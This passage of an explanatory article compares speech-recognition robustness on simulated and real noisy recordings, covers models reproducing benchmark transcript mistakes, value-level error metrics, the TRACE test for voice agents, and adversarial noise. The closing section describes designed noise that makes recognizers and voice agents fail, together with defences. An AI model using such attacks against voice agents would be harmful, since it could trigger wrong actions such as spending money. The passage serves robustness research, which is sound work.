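| Simulated: echo and room acoustics on audiobooks | wav2vec 2.0 large | 21.8 |
| Simulated: FFASR, close speech to high SNR | 15 leading systems | 5.7 |
| Simulated: FFASR, close speech to mid SNR | 15 leading systems | 16.1 |
| Simulated: FFASR, close speech to low SNR | 15 leading systems | 36.9 |

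For Whisper large-v2, moving the microphone across the room at a dinner party raised the error rate by nine times as many points as the echo and room acoustics did in the tests by Shah and colleagues. The dinner parties also had noise, overlapping speech and casual conversation, so an audiobook in a simulated room is a poor predictor of errors at a dinner party, even if the simulation was accurate. FFASR's mid and low bands, which combine noise with distance, raise the error rate by amounts much closer to those in real recordings. But the prediction depends on which band the tester picks, and nobody knows in advance which band matches a particular room.

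Whisper large-v2 had a WER of about 25.5% on dinner-party speech even on the close microphones, compared with 3.9% on audiobooks. A simulated test that starts from clean recordings of read speech leaves out this difference.

*BERSting at the Screams* cites a WER of 27% for the English-only Whisper medium on CHiME-6 as a benchmark of distant speech, but the score probably comes from the close microphones. Whisper large-v2 has a similar WER on those microphones, 25.5%, and a much higher one on the distant microphones, 52.5%.

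Errors on the Thai recordings also rose with microphone distance, mostly within the first 3 metres, as expected from room acoustics. After Tipaksorn and colleagues fine-tuned the Thai version of Whisper on all of their microphones, its error rate was 21.6% on the close microphones, 58.2% at 3 metres and 64.0% at 10 metres.

In cars, the microphones are nearer, but the engine and road add noise. Peng and colleagues tested recognizers on real Mandarin speech from inside cars. Whisper large-v3 had a character error rate of 45.1%, compared with 24.7% for the best system, FireRedLLM. Whisper is far more robust on English audiobooks with added noise, probably partly because its training in Chinese is weaker.

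### Whether the rankings agree

In Speech Robust Bench, Shah and colleagues ran the same recognizers on altered audiobooks and on real meetings, so the two rankings can be compared directly. The simulated tests correctly identified the weak models, wav2vec 2.0 base and SpeechT5, which degraded far more than the Parakeet models on both kinds of recording. Among the four Parakeet models, though, the rank correlation between the two orders is exactly 0, where 1 means identical and −1 means reversed. The larger transducer degraded least on the altered audiobooks but came third on the meetings recorded across the room, while the smaller CTC version degraded most on the audiobooks and came second on the meetings. Four models are too few to measure agreement precisely, but the result is plausible because the Parakeet models are within 2.7 points of each other on the simulated tests, and differences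 that small can easily disappear when the recordings also contain overlapping and unplanned speech.

Wav2vec 2.0 base lost more accuracy than Whisper in both the simulated and the real tests, but the gap was much smaller in the real ones. Averaged over the perturbations in Speech Robust Bench, wav2vec 2.0 base lost about four times as much accuracy as Whisper medium (23.8 points against 6.0). On the real phone recordings, moving to another room lowered the accuracy of wav2vec 2.0 base by 28 points and that of the English-only Whisper medium by 21, a ratio of 1.3. The phone test may understate the weakness of wav2vec 2.0 base, which already makes many errors on the nearby recordings and so has fewer correct words to lose. Even so, Whisper coped with distance far less well than the simulated figures would suggest.

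The ranking of recognizers can also differ between simulated and real recordings. In the tests by Tay and colleagues, simulated reverberation on read Chinese sentences raised the error rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by less than half as many points as that of Whisper large-v3. But on the real in-car Mandarin recordings, Gemini's character error rate was 64.5%, about 19 points worse than Whisper's. Neither the clean-speech results nor the reverberation-only results predicted that ranking. The reverberation and in-car tests differ in speaking style, noise and how the researchers prompted the models, so the reversal can't be attributed to the simulated reverberation alone. Gemini's error rate can also rise when it doesn't follow the required output format, a problem Peng and colleagues found in some models that take instructions.

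## What error rates on perturbed speech leave out

Even a test that perfectly simulated a noisy kitchen would measure only word error rate (WER). WER can be too low if the recognizer was trained on the test recordings, and a wrong house number counts the same as a missing "the". WER also doesn't measure what happens when someone acts on the transcript. Tests with ordinary noise don't show how well a recognizer handles noise designed to cause errors.

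### Familiar test speech

Developers can tune a recognizer to public test recordings, deliberately or not, until it scores better on them than on other speech. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, published in August 2026 by researchers at the voice AI company Hume AI, describes three methods for detecting this. The researchers tested 11 open models, including Whisper large-v3, on LibriSpeech and on VoxPopuli, a public set of speeches from the European Parliament. Each method uses passages whose official transcript can't be determined from the sound alone.

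VoxPopuli's official transcripts contain many errors. In *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird looked for them by finding places where four accurate recognizers all made the same correction. They found 1,113 likely mistakes in 745 clips, affecting about 3% of the words, and 93% of these also appear in corrections by human annotators. A recognizer that relies on the sound should rarely reproduce them. In one clip, the speaker says "Thank you, Mr. President," but the official transcript omits "Thank you", and so did six of the 11 models. When a computer voice unconnected to the European Parliament read the same sentence, all 11 included it.

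**Silenced numbers.** With a spoken number removed from the audio, some of the top-scoring models still wrote it exactly in 30 to 40% of cases on LibriSpeech. The rest of a sentence can make a number easier to guess, so the researchers also measured how much the recording itself contributed:

$$\lambda = \frac{\log p(r \mid x) - \log p(r \mid x_\emptyset)}{\text{number of characters in } r}$$

Here $r$ is the missing number, $x$ is the recording with only the number silenced, and $x_\emptyset$ is the same recording with everything silenced. On parliamentary speeches, this measure was 1.52 for Cohere's Transcribe model and fell to 0.54 when a generic computer voice read the same sentences. Since the words were the same, the drop suggests the model was using features of the original recordings. The same change raised the measure from 0.70 to 1.01 for Whisper large-v3, which suggests it relied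 on the surrounding words.

**Spelling.** LibriSpeech's transcripts use both "any one" and "anyone", which sound the same. The researchers measured how often a recognizer matched the transcript for each spelling and took the lower of the two rates. A recognizer that always writes "anyone" gets 0%, and one that chooses at random gets at most about 50%. Eight of the 11 models scored above 50%, so the recordings must have contained some cue to the spelling.

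The table shows how often seven of the models reproduced mistakes in the official transcripts. For the middle column, the researchers added eight seconds of unrelated conversation to the end of each clip. The last column uses parliamentary speeches from June 2026, after all the models were trained.

| Recognizer | VoxPopuli | VoxPopuli with conversation added | New speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30% | 6% | 12% |
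| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 23% | 5% | 15% |
| Granite Speech 4.1 2B | 21% | 20% | 12% |
| Phi-4 | 19% | 5% | 19% |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | 18% | 6% | 12% |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | 9% | 4% | 9% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 2% | 2% | 7% |

The first five are among the six models with the lowest WER on VoxPopuli, 5.4 to 5.8%. The other five models had a WER of at least 6.5%. Mistakes affect about 3% of the words, so reproducing 18 to 30% of them lowers a model's WER by about 0.5 to 0.9 points, which could account for much of the gap between the two groups.

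On the new speeches, the rates for all 11 models were between 7 and 19%. Models can therefore match some official mistakes without being familiar with the test set. Recognizers and parliamentary transcribers may both tidy up what people say.

#### What this means for perturbation tests

Perturbing the audio doesn't reliably remove the problem. When the researchers added white noise to VoxPopuli at an SNR of 10 dB, the rate fell to 3% for Canary-Qwen and 4% for Parakeet. The rate for Cohere's model stayed at 29% in noise and 26% in reverberation, and Granite and Phi-4 also kept reproducing the mistakes in both conditions.

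This can distort the measured degradation. If a share $m$ of the words in the official transcript are wrong, and the recognizer reproduces a share $q$ of those mistakes, the WER degradation includes an extra

$$m\,(q_{\text{clean}} - q_{\text{noisy}})$$

For Canary-Qwen, about 0.6 points of the apparent damage from noise comes from losing an unearned advantage. Cohere's model has nearly the same advantage in both conditions, so it cancels out when they are compared, but both error rates are about 0.9 points too low. For Whisper, the effect could add at most 0.06 points to the apparent damage.

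These figures apply only to VoxPopuli, because the researchers didn't repeat the noise and reverberation tests on LibriSpeech. On perturbed LibriSpeech, a model that can fill in numbers that were silenced in the audio might also fill in words masked by noise, which would make it look more robust than it is.

Whisper's scores on perturbed LibriSpeech probably owe little to familiarity with the dataset. The study didn't include wav2vec 2.0, whose English checkpoints may have learned some of LibriSpeech's conventions during fine-tuning, so it's unclear how much familiarity affects that model's scores. According to Lebryk and colleagues, the Open ASR Leaderboard now has a "Benchmark fitting" tab that applies the transcript-mistake and spelling probes to all its models, which should help fill this gap.

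Familiarity with the test data is unlikely to explain the large differences between the two families. In the tests by Shah and colleagues, ordinary perturbations degraded wav2vec 2.0 large by 16.4 points more than Whisper large-v2 on TED talks, which wav2vec 2.0 large never saw in training, and by about the same margin on LibriSpeech. But familiarity could easily explain a gap of a point or less between leading recognizers on a public test set.

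The habit seems to inflate test scores more than it harms transcription elsewhere. When the Hume AI researchers suppressed the associated signal inside several models, WER rose against the official VoxPopuli transcripts but fell by 25 to 40% against corrected ones. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* notes that a leaderboard's openness makes it useful but also easier to optimize for. Testing on private speech, as FFASR does, or on recordings newer than the models avoids most of the problem.

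### Words that matter more than others

Because WER counts "fifty" in place of "fifteen" the same as any other wrong word, some researchers count errors in important words separately. *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) uses an entity error rate, the share of names, medical terms and similar items that the transcript gets even partly wrong. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) applies the WER formula only to sums of money. The difference is important for a recognizer that sometimes invents text, because an invented price raises the money error rate but not the entity error rate, which only checks items that someone said.

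Zhong and Bezzam found that Whisper large-v3 kept 87.31% of the critical values in the Voice Code Bench test set and Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 kept 78.81%, at nearly the same WER. To make the test set, Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues (*VoiceCodeBench*, 2026) recorded 85 people reading workplace scenarios that contain 1,482 values of 26 kinds, including phone numbers, web addresses and file paths. A language model judges whether the transcript contains enough information to recover each value. For example, "212 555 0104" passes for the phone number 212-555-0104, but "500 micrograms" fails for a dose of 500 mg.

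For someone using a whole recording, it matters whether every value in it is correct. Baumgartner and colleagues found that this was true of 54.3% of the recordings for Whisper and 37.3% for Parakeet. The recordings contain 4.94 values on average, and by their scoring Whisper got 87.6% of individual values right. If errors were independent, the share of fully correct recordings would be about

$$0.876^{4.94} \approx 52\%$$

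which is close to the measured figure. A recognizer that is right about seven values in eight still gets something wrong in almost half of these recordings.

Whether the two models have the same WER depends on how it is calculated. Baumgartner and colleagues count either the spoken or the written form of a value as correct, such as "two one two" or "212". By that method Whisper's WER is 5.8% and Parakeet's is 9.3%, so Whisper is ahead on WER too. The shares of values kept hardly change (87.6% for Whisper and 78.6% for Parakeet), although Zhong and Bezzam used a different language model as the judge.

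The results for all 19 systems are better evidence that WER can mislead. AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro had the lowest WER, 4.3%, but ranked only twelfth for values kept, at 84.5%. OpenAI's gpt-live-transcribe kept the most values, 91.8%, with a WER of 5.9%. The rank correlation between WER and values kept was −0.28, where −1 would mean that a lower WER always goes with more values kept.

That correlation is uncertain. With 19 systems, the 95% range is roughly −0.65 to 0.2, and some of the systems come from the same company. The first version of the paper reported −0.73, using 12 systems and ordinary WER scoring. Both the systems and the scoring then changed, so it isn't clear which change weakened the correlation.

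WER is still a good measure for captions or meeting notes, where readers can work out small mistakes from context. It also needs only a correct transcript, while value scoring requires someone to mark the important words.

The Voice Code Bench recordings are clean dictation, so results on them don't measure how accurately recognizers transcribe values under noise or reverberation. The audio is public, so it would be simple to add perturbations and measure the drop in correctly transcribed values. Perturbations may well raise the error rate more for values than for other words, because a recognizer can often infer a missing "the" from the rest of the sentence but rarely a missing digit. If so, the increase in WER would understate the harm to anyone who needs exact numbers.

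### From transcripts to actions

A wrong house number does no damage if someone notices it before the package leaves. Voice agents, programs that carry out spoken requests, can ask the user to repeat a number or can act on a wrong one. *Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a test called TRACE, for task, recording, acoustics, comparison and effects, that measures which of these an agent does.

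In their example, a user says "Please send a package to fifteen Oak Street." The tester first defines the goal, which is exactly one active order for 15 Oak Street, and the prohibited actions, such as placing a wrong order or guessing the number. The tester then makes a copy of the recording with "fifteen" replaced by silence. The same agent handles the original and the copy in separate conversations, with the same settings and a simulated user who answers questions by fixed rules. The tester counts completed tasks, prohibited actions, successful recoveries and extra user turns.

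The request has eight words, so the WER is 12.5% whether the recognizer leaves out the silenced number or writes "fifty". Leaving it out at least gives the agent a reason to ask, while "fifty" gives it a plausible wrong address. If the recognizer happens to write "fifteen", the WER is 0%, but TRACE counts an order based on that guess as a failure because the agent had no way of knowing the number. The models that fill in silenced numbers on LibriSpeech look better by WER for doing so.

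A voice agent can also act wrongly on a perfect transcript. If the user gives a street number as "fifty, sorry, fifteen" and the agent places the order after "fifty", the package goes to the wrong address.

Ivry and colleagues illustrate the scoring with figures for ten recordings, all of them hypothetical:

| Hypothetical outcome | Original audio | Number removed |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reached | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
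| Conversations with a prohibited action | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Goal reached with no prohibited action | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Recoveries completed, out of those attempted | 1 of 1 | 6 of 8 |
| Extra user turns per conversation | 0.1 | 0.8 |

In the one failure on the original audio, the agent reached the goal, but it placed a wrong order and had to correct it, which still counts against it. Ten recordings are far too few for a real test. Even if the three-conversation drop came from three pairs that all changed for the worse, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided, in either direction, one time in four.

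Measurements suggest that recognition errors don't always lead to failed tasks. Ivry and colleagues describe a study that turned written requests into speech, added noise, and found only modest changes in how well models called the right software tools. In *τ-Elicitation* (2026), agents had to collect details such as phone numbers and medication names from simulated callers. Making the callers harder to deal with lowered the success rate by 3.6 points in one setup and 4.2 in the other, and neither drop was statistically clear. Mispronunciation lowered success by only 0.5 points, but it raised the rate of spelling requests by 24 points and added 26 seconds. Good agents can apparently make up for many errors by taking more of the user's time, so a test that counts only completed tasks would miss much of the effect on users.

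TRACE is only a proposal, and its creators have not yet tried it on a range of agents. In their example, the user's replies are free of noise, but in a real kitchen noise would probably also affect the answer to "What is the street number?" Such a test wouldn't replace WER, because if an agent sends a package to the wrong address, the transcript helps show whether the recognizer misheard the number or the agent mishandled it.

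### Noise designed to cause errors

Someone can also design noise to make a recognizer fail, and this noise is often so faint that people barely notice it. A recognizer that copes well with traffic and background voices may still do badly with it.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) explain why in *Robustness of classifiers*. A recording with $d$ samples can be treated as a point in a space with $d$ dimensions, and a program that sorts recordings into categories changes its answer when the point crosses a boundary. Some direction leads to the boundary by the shortest route. Random noise moves the point in a random direction, and only a small part of that movement goes towards the boundary. If the boundary is nearly flat, the random noise needed to change the answer is larger than the smallest designed noise by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$:

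$$\|r_{\text{random}}\| \approx \sqrt{d}\;\|r_{\text{designed}}\|$$

A three-second recording has 48,000 samples, so the factor is about 219, or 47 dB. This is a rough guide for speech recognition, because the theory covers programs that choose one category, while a recognizer produces a sentence. But it shows why good results in random noise are weak evidence of safety against noise designed to cause errors.

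Speech Robust Bench includes noise designed to cause errors. Some is made separately for each recording, and some is a single noise reused on many recordings, which Shah and colleagues consider more realistic. With noise made for each recording, WER rose by 31.1 points for wav2vec 2.0 large, 53.6 for Whisper large-v2 and 88.5 for Whisper base, averaged over LibriSpeech and TED talks. Under ordinary perturbations, wav2vec 2.0 large and Whisper large-v2 rank in the opposite order.

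The advantage of wav2vec 2.0 is less general than these averages suggest. On LibriSpeech, the two large models had almost equal increases, at 44.3 points for wav2vec 2.0 and 43.6 for Whisper. The increase for the self-trained wav2vec 2.0 checkpoint was larger, at 58.0. The lead of wav2vec 2.0 comes from the TED talks, where the increase was 17.9 points for wav2vec 2.0 large and 63.6 for Whisper large-v2. With the reused noise, Whisper large-v2 did better, with an average increase of 6.2 points against 16.6 for wav2vec 2.0 large.

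A small increase in error rate can also mean that harmful noise exists but the search failed to find it. wav2vec 2.0 large degraded about equally on LibriSpeech and the TED talks under ordinary perturbations, so its much better result on the TED talks under designed noise is surprising. A second, independent search would test whether the model really resists designed noise on those recordings.

Training on ordinary noise doesn't reliably protect recognizers against adversarial attacks. In *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024) trained four types of recognizer with and without added noise, reverberation and changes of speed. The additions made some types harder to fool, but made practically no difference to the one built on wav2vec 2.0. That model also gained little in ordinary noise, where its WER fell only from 5.39%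 to 5.12%, possibly because its pre-training had already provided most of the benefit.

Olivier and Raj (2021) built a defence against designed noise, described in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, that combines speech clean-up with voting among several transcripts. Its strongest version withstood every inaudible designed noise they tried and failed only under very strong distortion. But they could test only the attacks available in 2021, and newer ones may be more effective. The risk also depends on how the recognizer is used. In their tests, Shah and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the recognizer's inner workings and wants it to fail, which is unlikely for lecture captions but more plausible for a voice agent that can spend money.
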